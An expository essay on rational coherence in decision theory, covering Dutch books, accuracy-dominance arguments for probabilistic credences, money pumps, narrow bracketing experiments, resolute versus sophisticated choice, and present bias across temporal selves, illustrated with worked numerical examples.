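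So if her credences are 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. If a bookie sells her both for $1.30, she loses 30 cents, because exactly one ticket wins. If she wants money, buying both tickets is worse than buying neither in every state. If her credences had added up to less than 1, such as 0.4 and 0.5, the bookie would have bought the tickets from her instead, paying 90 cents for a pair certain to return $1.

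A bookie can find a similar set of bets against anyone who breaks any of the axioms. Suppose an agent's credence is 0.2 that the grey horse will win the race, 0.3 that the bay will, and 0.6 that one or the other will. The bookie sells her a $1 ticket on "grey or bay" for 60 cents and buys $1 tickets on the grey and on the bay from her for 20 and 30 cents. She has spent 60 cents and received 50. If either horse wins, she collects $1 on the first ticket but must pay $1 on one of the others, so she loses 10 cents whichever horse wins the race.

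John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that an agent with consistent credences is safe from books of this kind. According to her credences, each bet priced at her credence has an average value of zero, and so does any finite bundle of such bets. A bundle that lost money in every state would have an average value below zero, so no such bundle exists.

Lewis's version of the argument defends conditionalization. Suppose the commuter plans to raise her credence in a late train only to 0.5 if she sees snow, when it should go to 0.75. In the evening the bookie sells her two tickets at prices she considers fair. One costs $75 and pays $100 if the train is late, with a full refund if it doesn't snow. The other costs $4 and pays $20 if it snows. If it doesn't snow, she gets the $75 back and loses $4. If it snows, she makes $16 on the second ticket but sells the first back for $50, which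 she now considers fair, and loses $9 overall. The newer revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the bookie needs her to have such a plan. If she ends up at 0.5 one morning without having planned to, he has no basis for choosing bets that guarantee her a loss.

### Is a lost bet a fault in a belief?

Most people will never meet a bookie who knows their credences, and anyone who does can refuse to bet. Some defenders of the Dutch book argument therefore imagine a person who has to post prices for bets and let an opponent choose which side of each bet to take. If the opponent wants to make money, the person should post consistent prices to avoid a guaranteed loss. But she could post consistent prices even if her credences were inconsistent.

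Hájek raised another difficulty, which he called the Czech book. A bookie who buys both coin tickets from her for $1.30 will collect only $1, so her inconsistent credences earn her 30 cents for sure. If a possible sure loss counts against her credences, it seems that a possible sure gain should count in their favour. Hájek answers that people should accept bets that look favourable to them as well as bets that look exactly fair. Someone with credences of 0.45 and 0.55 would then also sell the tickets at 60 and 70 cents, because she thinks they are worth less, and she would make the same sure gain without being open to the sure loss.

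The Dutch book argument also assumes that an agent who would accept each bet alone will accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both, because he could lose his bus fare and have to walk home. More generally, Schwarz argues that an agent who cares about the net result of all her transactions has no obvious reason to make every trade that looks good on its own. Defenders can restate the prizes in units of utility, which already account for needs like bus fare, but they then have to assume that the values of separate bets add up.

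This last objection shows what is wrong with the woman who buys both coin tickets. Nobody would pay $1.30 for an envelope with a dollar in it, and she buys the same thing only because it comes as two tickets. Ramsey seems to have had this in mind when he wrote of someone whose choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". On this reading, the cunning bettor only exposes the flaw vividly. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Brad Armendt also treats the argument as a kind of drama. He calls the flaw "divided-mind" inconsistency, meaning that the woman gives conflicting evaluations of the same option.

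That answers the complaint that the bets may never come up, since her evaluations conflict whether or not anyone exploits them. It doesn't fully answer the complaint that losing money is no error of belief. David Christensen tried to answer that one by considering a "simple agent" who values only money, and each extra dollar equally. He argued that her inconsistent credences justify treating a set of bets as fair when it can't be, so the credences themselves must be defective, and would be just as defective in anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that credences don't make any bet fair without preferences. Christensen has found fault with the combination of the two, and the same credences might do no harm alongside other preferences.

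*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects all arguments that judge a state of mind by what it leads to. It extends the objections against Dutch books to the money pump argument against circular preferences, in which a series of trades drains the agent's money. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that many philosophers think such losses only reveal irrationality and don't explain it.

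These objections weaken the Dutch book more as an argument about belief than as an example of self-defeating action. A person who buys both tickets has undercut herself, because she wanted money and could have kept her 30 cents. A person with the same credences who never meets a bookie hasn't undercut herself, so to show that something is wrong with her credences, we need a standard of success that applies directly to beliefs.

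### Closer to the truth in every world

Accuracy is such a standard. If the coin lands heads, the ideal credences are 1 in heads and 0 in tails. We can measure how far someone's credences fall short by squaring the gap between each credence and its ideal, then adding up the squares. Forecasters call this the *Brier score*. De Finetti did the early mathematics, and the philosopher James Joyce turned it into an argument about rational belief in 1998.

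| Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Squared error if heads | Squared error if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting 0.15 from each credence in the first row gives the pair in the second row, which adds up to 1. The new pair is closer to the truth by 0.045 whichever way the coin lands. This is strict dominance again, with credences as the options and possible worlds in place of goals. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 don't dominate the original pair, because they do worse if the coin lands tails. So the test rules out 0.6 and 0.7 without requiring the believer to think the coin is fair, just as it ruled out some of Alice's endings without requiring her to prefer a particular fruit.

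The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general result. Each inconsistent set of credences has a consistent set that strictly dominates it, and nothing dominates a consistent set, even in the weaker Pareto sense. This holds for any measure of accuracy that is continuous and *strictly proper*, meaning that every consistent believer expects her own credences to score better than any others.

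The argument depends on the second condition. If we measured error by the plain gap, without squaring it, the credences 0.6 and 0.7 would have an error of 1.1 if heads and 0.9 if tails. For any pair of credences, the two errors would add up to 2, so a pair that did better than another in one world would do worse in the other. No pair would dominate another, and the argument would fail. But there is a good reason not to use the plain gap. A person with a credence of 0.6 in heads would expect an error of 0.48 if she kept her credence and only 0.4 if she moved it to 1, so she would have a reason to become certain without any new evidence. When the gap is squared, she expects a credence of 0.6 to have the lowest error.

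Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that pursuing accuracy can conflict with following the evidence. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Your credence in heads fits your evidence, but every pair that dominates yours has a different credence in heads. You can still avoid being dominated without changing that credence by lowering your credence in tails to 0.3. The new pair doesn't dominate the old one, because its error is higher if the coin lands tails (0.98 against 0.65). However, its average error, weighted by the known chance, is lower (0.42 against 0.51). The objection shows that dominance alone doesn't lead to the right credences here, but it doesn't show that inconsistent credences are reasonable.

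Suppose a mind reader controls whether some claim is true. If your credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its denial, he makes the claim true, and your squared error is only 0.05. If you have any other credences, he makes the claim false when your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise, so your error is at least 0.25. You therefore do better with the inconsistent pair. Dominance fails here, as it did for the student deciding whether to study, because the choice affects which state comes about.

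Dominance also rules out much less inconsistency in plain beliefs, which have no numbers attached. If a true belief scores +1, a false one −2, and suspending judgment 0, then believing two claims that can't both be true scores −1 at best, so suspending judgment on both is better in every world. But suppose someone believes of each ticket in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner that it will lose. She can be certain that one of these beliefs is false, yet together they score 99 − 2 = 97 in every world, and no other set of beliefs about the tickets scores higher in every world.

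None of this makes an inconsistent believer incoherent in action. The retired teacher may not care about being right about the *Iliad*, but a believer who does care, and who could make her credences consistent, undercuts one of her goals by leaving them as they are.

### When a reasonable choice turns out worst

Broome describes a woman, Lois, who has a piece of fish in front of her and has no way of knowing that it contains salmonella. Suppose she chose it over an omelette because she expected to enjoy it more, and all she wants is a pleasant supper, a good night's sleep and a day at work tomorrow. She gets none of these, so the fish turns out worse than the omelette on every one of her goals. But Lois hasn't undercut herself, because she couldn't have avoided the error.

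If Ben happens to find a £50 note on the bus, he ends the day richer than if he had stayed near home, but he still chose an option he expected to cost him £3 and bring no benefit.

An agent can be at fault for an error and still be coherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she overrates her evidence. If she bets on them and loses, we can criticise her, but her bet fits her belief. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between coherence and reasonableness, and the fan lacks only reasonableness. If we counted every careless belief as incoherence, we could no longer tell people who misjudge the world from people who work against themselves. A drawback of the distinction is that a gambler whose wishful thinking convinces him that he is about to win may be perfectly coherent. Someone who watched Lois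 eat the fish also couldn't tell whether she was unlucky or reckless without finding out what she believed.

The same distinction applies to bets. A bookie who has bribed a jockey can be sure of taking your money, but he needs information that you don't have, so your loss isn't evidence about how well your attitudes fit together. A bookie can sell you the two coin tickets at a profit knowing only your credences, and you can see as well as he can that one ticket will win and the other will lose.

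This distinction is less clear in mathematics. Suppose a woman who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved has a credence of 0.9 in it, and sells a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the theorem is true. The theorem couldn't have been false, so she was bound to lose 10 cents. Her credence was also inconsistent on a strict version of the second axiom, which requires a credence of 1 in every necessary truth. But she could no more have foreseen the loss than the chess player could find a win thirty moves deep, and the sale was no more incoherent than Lois's supper.

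## Can choices that each make sense add up to a loss on every goal?

Lois made a single choice, so we could judge it by itself. An agent that makes several choices can choose sensibly each time and still end up with less of everything it wants than it could have had.

Nadia is a gardener who wants money and free days. In April she gains a free day by paying a helper £300 to do a day's work in her place. In May she gives up two free days to dig for a customer who pays her £200.

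| What Nadia does | Money | Free days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | 0 |
| Hires the helper only | −£300 | +1 |
| Takes the digging only | +£200 | −2 |
| Both | −£100 | −1 |

Each trade gives Nadia something she wants, so refusing it wouldn't be better on both goals. This is still true in May, after she has spent the £300. If she turns the digging down, she is £300 poorer with one extra free day. If she accepts it, she is £100 poorer with one fewer free day. Neither result is better on both goals. But accepting both offers leaves her with less money and less free time than refusing both. Refusing both therefore strictly dominates accepting both, so Nadia's choices together fail even the strict test, which Alice's never failed.

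We can't say which trade was the mistake. Hiring the helper makes sense if a free day is worth at least £300 to Nadia, and digging makes sense if a free day is worth at most £100. Someone with no settled price for her time might find each trade acceptable when it comes, but no single price justifies both. The fault is in the combination, so we have to test policies for dominance rather than single acts.

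If no gardener could have expected the May offer, Nadia was unlucky, like Lois, because she never had the chance to compare accepting both offers with accepting neither. If such offers come every spring, she did have that chance, but she doesn't have to predict each offer to avoid the loss. She could settle on a price, say £200 a day, and buy free days only below it and sell them only above it. She would then refuse both offers. Every trade that follows this rule raises the total of her money and her free days, valued at £200 each, so no series of them can leave her with less of both than she started with.

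A fixed price isn't always enough to avoid such a loss. Suppose Alice values an orange at 1½ apples. She trades her only orange for 2 apples, then gets an offer of 3 apples and has no orange left to trade. To avoid this, she has to anticipate the better offer. But the number of combinations to consider grows quickly. Ten offers that she can take or leave make 1,024 combinations, and thirty make more than a billion. So when we judge a policy, as when we judge a single option, we need to allow for what the agent could reasonably have worked out.

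### Circular preferences and the money pump

The pizza diner in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores fits these preferences, so a fixed price can't help her. She pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps for onion and back to mushroom for free. Each swap gets her a slice she prefers to the one she has, but she ends up with mushroom again, a penny poorer. Since she still prefers pineapple to mushroom, she would then pay again. This is a *money pump*, a series of offers that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for no gain.

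*Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends this kind of reasoning, gives a more lifelike example, set in 1955. A candidate for a university job can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige costs him little. But he prefers assistant to full, because it pays a lot more. If he starts with the full professor's contract, a dean who charges $20 per change can move him to assistant, then to associate, then back to full. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less. His two goals, prestige and pay, are ordinary, but he loses money because he chooses by prestige when the gap in pay is small and by pay when it is large.

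The argument assumes that the diner wants the penny and prefers each slice by enough to pay something for it. Her preferences must stay the same throughout, and she must not care how she came by a slice. If a mushroom slice tasted better to her after a series of trades, she would have gained something for her penny. (*Money-Pump Arguments* counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise any series of choices could be defended this way.) Finally, she has to know from the start which offers are coming, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality.

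But if she knows what is coming, she can look ahead. At the last offer she would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting the onion means ending up with mushroom, and she would rather keep her pineapple. She therefore pays a penny for the pineapple and stops there, which is a fair purchase given her tastes. Game theorists call working from the last choice back to the first *backward induction*.

The waiter can get round this by changing his offers. The diner starts with her mushroom slice, and the trading ends once she accepts any offer. The waiter first asks for a penny to leave her slice alone. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for onion, and if she refuses that, for pineapple. She reasons that she would accept the pineapple, since she prefers it to mushroom. She would therefore accept the onion before that, since she prefers onion to pineapple. So her choice now is between keeping the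 mushroom for a penny and ending up with onion, and she pays the penny. She could have kept the slice for nothing by refusing all three offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the "Upfront Money Pump" and has a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000.

Few waiters behave like this, but the argument also applies when nobody is trying to trick the agent. Yudkowsky notes that the penny can stand for the time the diner spends moving slices around, which she loses and nobody gains. Nadia's helper and customer aren't trying to exploit her either, and they may never have met. She loses because the price of her time varies and she considers one offer at a time.

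### Two gambles on the same page

There is good evidence that people consider offers one at a time, even when they can see both. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once and to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
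| First | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

The most common pair was A with D, which 73% chose. Only 3% chose B with C. We can find out what each pair amounts to by adding the sure sum to the gamble:

- A with D gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.
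- B with C gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

So B with C is better by $10 at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined odds to another 86 people, all of them chose B with C.

B with C stochastically dominates A with D, but it does not do better in every case. If the two gambles are independent, there is about a 19% chance that A with D wins $240 when B with C would have lost $750. Still, nobody who wants money has a reason to prefer smaller sums at the same odds.

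Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with *prospect theory*, their account of how people judge risks. It says that people tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses. In this case, people give up $10 on average to avoid a risk in the first decision, then take on a risk of the same size in the second. Using real money made little difference. Tversky and Kahneman divided the sums by 50, added a third decision with only gains, and told 126 new participants that one in ten of them would play for real money. This time 60% chose A with D and 6% chose B with C.

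Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, call the habit of evaluating decisions separately "narrow bracketing". They repeated the experiment in London with 190 people, mostly students, in four groups. In one group, 53 people could win or lose up to £10 of real money, and 28% chose A with D. In another, 44 people considered the same sums with no real stakes, and 34% chose A with D, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a third, 48 people considered imaginary sums a hundred times larger, and 54% chose A with D. The remaining 45 people played for real money but chose directly among the four combined results, and none chose A with D.

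Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans about larger, imaginary sums, and report the gambling choices of 1,130 of them. They used the original pair of decisions and three new pairs, and in each pair A with D is the worse combination.

| Pair of decisions | A with D | B with C | Chose A with D as two decisions | Chose A with D when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% +$240, 75% −$760 | 25% +$250, 75% −$750 | 66% | 6% |
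| New pair 1 | 50% $0, 50% −$1,000 | 50% +$100, 50% −$1,000 | 50% | 29% |
| New pair 2 | 50% +$1,500, 50% +$500 | 50% +$1,600, 50% +$500 | 50% | Not asked |
| New pair 3 | 50% +$950, 50% −$700 | 50% +$950, 50% −$550 | 40% | 3% |

The fall from 66% to 6% is strong evidence that people didn't want the worse combination and failed to notice that they were choosing it. The 29% is harder to explain, because these people could see that one option was worse and took it anyway. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation. They estimate that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of decisions, but this figure is rough because their model assumes that everyone has the same tastes in gambles.

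Choices that each make sense can also add up to a loss when a person doesn't treat losses differently from gains. Suppose Omar would take a sure £41 over a coin toss for £0 or £100. He is less cautious with larger prizes, and would take a coin toss for £1,000 or £1,100 over a sure £1,047. If he faces both decisions and treats them separately, he ends up with £1,041 or £1,141. The opposite choices would have given him £1,047 or £1,147 at the same odds.

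Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a pair exists for every narrow bracketer except one who would give up the same amount to avoid a gamble even if the same sum were added to every prize. Economists widely agree that this exception isn't the best description of people. In a further model, even a slight tendency to bracket narrowly is enough. If a narrow bracketer faces many varied decisions, just one such pair among them therefore makes his choices dominated overall. Rabin and Weizsäcker don't estimate how often that happens outside the laboratory or how much it costs.

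### By the moment, with foresight, or by a plan

The people in these experiments saw all their options at once. When choices come one after another, an agent also has to deal with what it will want later. Yudkowsky gives an example based on the Allais paradox, a pattern in people's choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

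Suppose a machine has a switch with two settings. A pays a certain $1 million, and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the machine pays anything at all. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so someone with the usual preferences would pay a penny to move the switch to B. If she wins the toss, A is a certain $1 million again, and she would pay another penny to move the switch back. She can move it to B only before the toss. Her outcome depends on how she makes choices over time.

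If she follows her preference at each moment, she pays both pennies and finishes at A, where she started. Leaving the switch alone would have been better whichever way the coin landed. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes two kinds of agent who choose this way. A *myopic* agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will keep to it. Here a naive agent plans to move the switch to B and leave it there, changes her mind after the toss, and loses the same two pennies.

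If she has foresight, she predicts that she would move the switch back, so she never pays to move it. Economists call this *sophisticated choice*. She keeps her pennies, but she also gives up the 45% chance of $5 million that she wanted at the start.

If she keeps to a plan, she pays one penny and, after winning the toss, leaves the switch at B even though she would now prefer the certain million. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice* in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

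Foresight and resolution both avoid waste in this case, but foresight does not protect an agent from every money pump. In the upfront pump, the diner plans to pay a penny for her own slice, and then does so. This is a counterexample to the 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which claims that a foresighted agent is safe from money pumps in general because she never departs from the plan she forms.

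A resolute diner, who picks a plan and refuses to reconsider it, could avoid the loss. She has no favourite slice, because for each one there is another she prefers, but she can still rule out some plans. One rule in *Money-Pump Arguments* excludes an option if some other option beats it and everything it beats. This excludes paying for the mushroom slice, because keeping it for free is better and also beats onion. She can then pick any of the three slices without the fee.

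### How foresight can cost a dollar

Circular preferences are an extreme case, but foresight can also fail an agent whose preferences don't go in circles. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, starts from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3, than on black, whose chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. To put numbers on this, suppose an agent values a $100 bet on red at $33.33 and a $100 bet on black or on yellow at $25. Someone will toss a coin and then draw a ball, and she has two options:

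- She can take a ticket now. It pays $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. She also gets $1 whatever happens.
- She can wait for the toss. She may then have a $100 bet on red, or a $100 bet on the coin's colour, which is black after heads and yellow after tails. If she bets on the coin's colour, she also gets $2 whatever happens.

The ticket has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, because the coin is equally likely to pick black or yellow and the two together make up 2/3 of the balls. It is therefore worth $34.33 to her. If she waits and bets on the colour the coin picks, she wins the $100 in the same cases but gets $2 instead of $1, so she ends up $1 better off whatever happens.

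But she foresees that she wouldn't follow it. After heads, a bet on black with the $2 would be worth $27 to her and a bet on red would be worth $33.33, so she would bet on red. Waiting is therefore worth only $33.33, and she takes the ticket.

A resolute agent waits, bets on the coin's colour, and ends up with the extra dollar. But she isn't maximising expected utility. To see why, suppose there is no ticket and the alternative to red is black whether the coin lands heads or tails. The coin no longer evens out the unknown mix, so her best plan is to bet on red either way. After heads, she now chooses red over black, though she chose black over red in the original case and the two bets are the same. An expected utility maximiser would have the same credence in black in both cases and make the same choice. So an agent can follow an undominated policy without maximising expected utility.

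But she then can't judge one part of the problem without considering the rest, and comparing every complete plan may take too much computation. Jaffray looks for methods that need less computation by treating the agent as a series of *temporal selves*, one for each time at which it chooses. In the simplest method, each self rules out only moves that belong to no undominated plan. This prevents money pumps but doesn't always prevent dominated policies. The agent's moves after heads and after tails may come from two different undominated plans, and a plan that combines them may be dominated.

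A stronger method starts with a list of plans that are certain to be undominated. Jaffray builds the list by giving each possible event a positive weight, finding the plan with the highest weighted average payoff, and repeating this with other weights. The selves then choose in turn, starting from the last choice and working back, and each picks the plan she likes best from those still available on the list. Each plan on the list is also the best one for some agent that maximises average payoff, so someone who watched her solve a single problem might think she was that kind of agent. If the selves will give up only a limited amount for the plan, they may not find one that they all accept.

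### Acting against a present preference

The trouble with a resolute agent is that after the coin lands heads, she bets on black even though she prefers the bet on red and is free to take it. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, and rejects resolution as a way out of money pumps. On this view, it is odd for her choice after heads to depend on what she would have done after tails.

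*On The Independence Axiom* explains Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must obey independence, one of the conditions of expected utility theory, if it always follows its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. Resolute agents escape this result only because they also consider the parts of the plan that are no longer possible.

Critics of resolute choice can argue that an agent who keeps to her plan against her present preference seems to defeat herself in a new way. If she has instead come to prefer keeping to the plan, they can reply that her preferences have changed and that she has not shown the original ones were harmless.

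*On The Independence Axiom* replies that she is acting like anyone who keeps a commitment that was the best one to make but has become burdensome. Jaffray adds that the selves should find it easier to cooperate because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

This reply seems good enough for coherence of action. The test is whether the agent could have had more of everything she wanted, and a resolute agent with a well-chosen plan could not, whether she keeps to it reluctantly or gladly. The dilemma is a bigger problem for someone who wants to show that the agent's original preferences were rational.

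An agent may also be unable to keep to a plan. Suppose Nadia knows in April that she will take the digging in May, whatever she decides now. If she hires the helper, she ends up £100 and one day down. If she doesn't, she ends up £200 up and two days down. Neither outcome is better on both goals, so neither choice is a mistake in April. But if she hires him, she ends the spring with less money and less free time than if she had refused both offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a similar excuse for the diner, who can't make her later self refuse the onion and the pineapple, and replies that only her own preferences prevent it. The same is true of Nadia. If she could have turned down the digging in May but didn't want to, then refusing both offers was feasible, and she undercut her own goals.

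## What if the goals concern timing or change over time?

Nadia wanted the same two things, money and free days, in both April and May. Some agents instead want events to follow a certain pattern over time, and others want different things at different times. Either kind may turn down today what it accepted last week, so we have to know which kind an agent is before we can say whether it has undercut itself.

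Marta cares about rhythm. She is a freelance illustrator who can earn £800 in each of the next six weeks. She wants money, and she also wants regular rest, which she measures by the longest stretch she works without a week off. Here are five of her possible plans, with W for a week of work and R for a week of rest:

| Plan | Pay | Longest stretch of work | Plan that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWWWWW | £4,800 | 6 weeks | None |
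| WWWRWW | £4,000 | 3 weeks | None |
| WWWWWR | £4,000 | 5 weeks | WWWRWW |
| WWRWWR | £3,200 | 2 weeks | None |
| RRWWWW | £3,200 | 4 weeks | WWWRWW |

We score both goals on the whole six weeks, and the Pareto test then works as it did for Alice's fruit. Taking two weeks off at the start is strictly dominated, because WWWRWW pays more and has a shorter unbroken stretch of work. If Marta follows WWWRWW, she turns down £800 in week 4 and accepts £800 in week 5. Someone who saw only those two weeks might think she had changed her mind about the money, but her goals are the same throughout.

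*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows when a goal needs this kind of memory in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The paper starts from preferences over whole histories. If these preferences meet the standard conditions of expected utility theory, we can reward each step by the amount it adds to the score of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering the whole history. The reward can depend on the latest step alone only if the preferences also meet another condition, which is that putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them but can't create or reverse a difference.

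Marta's preferences break this condition. Taken alone, RW and WR are equally good to her, since her longest stretch is one week in both. Put a week of work in front of each, and WRW is better than WWR. So no fixed score for a week of work and a week of rest can represent what she wants, though she can still follow her plan by keeping count of her recent weeks. (Goals over whole histories can be so permissive that they excuse anything, but Marta's do rule out two of the plans in the table.)

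### When the wants themselves change

Suppose a woman gives her piano away at 30 because she wants the room, and at 50 pays £3,000 for another because she misses playing. Her goals have changed, so if we judge her whole life by what she wants at either age, we favour the goals she had at that age over the goals she had at the other.

We can avoid taking sides by treating her as a series of temporal selves and taking each self's goals into account. Let Uₜ(h) be the score that the self at time t gives to a history h. A course of action y is worse than x for every self if Uₜ(x) > Uₜ(y) at every time t. This is strict dominance with selves in place of goals. If a self has several goals and no settled way of combining them, x must be better on each of that self's goals.

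Giving the piano away passes this test if the only alternative was to keep it at home, because that would have taken the room from her younger self. But suppose a friend had offered to store it for free. The younger self would still have had her room, and the older self would have had her piano and £3,000 more. If both care about the savings, both would have been better off. She undercut herself if she could have foreseen at 30 that she might want the piano back.

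Economists distinguish two ways preferences can stay the same over time. Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, call preferences *time-consistent* if a plan that is best at one date is still best at every later date, and *time-invariant* if shifting the choice and all its outcomes by the same amount of time doesn't change them. A man who has wanted for years to be in Lisbon on his fiftieth birthday is time-consistent but not time-invariant, because the date matters to him. Someone who always prefers a small treat now to a larger one later, but would choose the larger one if both were delayed by a month, may be time-invariant but is not time-consistent, because she abandons her plan to wait whenever the smaller treat is close.

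Her pattern is called *present bias*. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that almost everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most of us would put the work off. In their model, a person at any given time counts what happens then in full and multiplies everything later by the same fraction.

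### One coupon and four films

O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film, who can't afford to pay for another. The cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next week, a great one the week after, and a film with Johnny Depp in week 4. They are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her on the day she sees them. She halves all later rewards, so her selves value the films still to come as follows:

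| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self in week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Self in week 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Self in week 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Self in week 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

If she doesn't foresee her weakness, she skips the first two films because she expects to wait for the fourth. In week 3, the third film is worth 8 to her and waiting for the fourth is worth only 6.5, so she uses the coupon.

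If she does foresee it, she knows she would go in week 3. In week 2, waiting would get her the third film, worth 4 to her then, so she would go that week and have 5 at once. In week 1, she knows that waiting would get her the second film, worth 2.5 to her then, so she goes to the mediocre film for 3.

Every self ranks this outcome below waiting for week 4. The self in week 1 gets 3 but would have got 6.5 by waiting. The later selves value the fourth film at 6.5 or 13, so they also prefer it, even if they count the memory of the first film at its full value of 3. The agent without foresight does better, because her self in week 3 prefers the third film to any other, so no other choice would have been better for every self.

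Foresight helps when the cost comes first. Suppose that instead of using a coupon she has to give up one of the four Saturdays to write a report, and miss that week's film. Without foresight she puts the report off until week 4 and misses the film worth 13, although every self would rather have missed the first film. With foresight she writes it in week 2, because she knows she would otherwise leave it until week 4. No other date is better for every self, since the self in week 1 likes week 2 best. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that, in their model, agents with foresight always choose an undominated course when costs come first, and agents without it always do so when rewards come first.

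Even a slight bias toward the present can lead to a large loss. Suppose the coupon is good for 30 weeks, each film is 10% better than the last, and the agent values any later reward at 90% of a present one. Next week's film is then worth 0.9 × 1.1, or 99%, of this week's, so if she is sure that she would go next week, she goes now. In week 29 she would go rather than wait for the last film. Foreseeing that, she would go in week 28, and so on back to week 1, so she sees the worst film of the thirty. The last film is nearly 16 times as good, and every one of her weekly selves would have preferred it to the first. An agent who didn't foresee her own later choices would have waited until week 29.

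These are failures from the point of view of every self, but an agent can also choose a plan that is worse on some days and better on none. O'Donoghue and Rabin give numbers that fit a man who has promised to go to one of three parties. Friday's is worth 0 to him, with a hangover worth −1 the next day. Saturday's is worth 5, with a hangover worth −8 the next day. Sunday's is a lunch worth 1, with no hangover. He halves the value of anything after the current day, however much later it comes. On Saturday he would value that day's party at 5 − 4 = 1 and the lunch at 0.5, so he would go to the party. He foresees this on Friday, when Saturday's party is worth (5 − 8)/2 = −1.5 to him and Friday's is worth −0.5, so he goes to Friday's. If he had waited for the lunch, he would have been no worse off on Friday and better off on both Saturday and Sunday.

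A single self's objection is enough to block the verdict of the all-selves test, and this weakness grows with the number of selves. Three of the four selves prefer the fourth film to the third, but the self in week 3 does not. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the test is too strong for this reason, and they prefer to judge a person from an imagined week 0 in which she makes no decision and counts all later weeks equally. By that standard, the agent without foresight loses 5 and the agent with foresight loses 10. This seems a sensible way to measure the harm done by poor self-control, but it overrules the self in week 3. If she sees the third film, she does not undercut all her selves, because she gives up something that most of them wanted for something that one of them wanted more.

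### Two goals, two discount rates

Present bias can arise in an agent whose goals never change. Suppose a farmer wants security and comfort, and both improve with her income. Her *discount factor*, the value today of one unit received tomorrow, is 0.9 for security and 0.5 for comfort. She gives the two scores equal weight and adds them.

| Option | Security | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
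| 13.5 tomorrow | 12.15 | 6.75 | 18.9 |
| 10 tomorrow | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 13.5 the day after | 10.94 | 3.38 | 14.31 |

She chooses 10 today over 13.5 tomorrow. But if both payments come a day later, she plans to wait for the 13.5. The next day, she faces the choice in the first two rows and takes the 10 after all.

The reversal happens because she discounts future comfort more steeply than future security. Her combined discount factor for the next day is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. For the day after that it is about 0.76, then 0.81, and it keeps rising towards 0.9. Her plans for the distant future therefore mostly reflect her wish for security. Each morning she gives the two goals equal weight again, so comfort matters more to her when she makes the choice than it did when she planned it.

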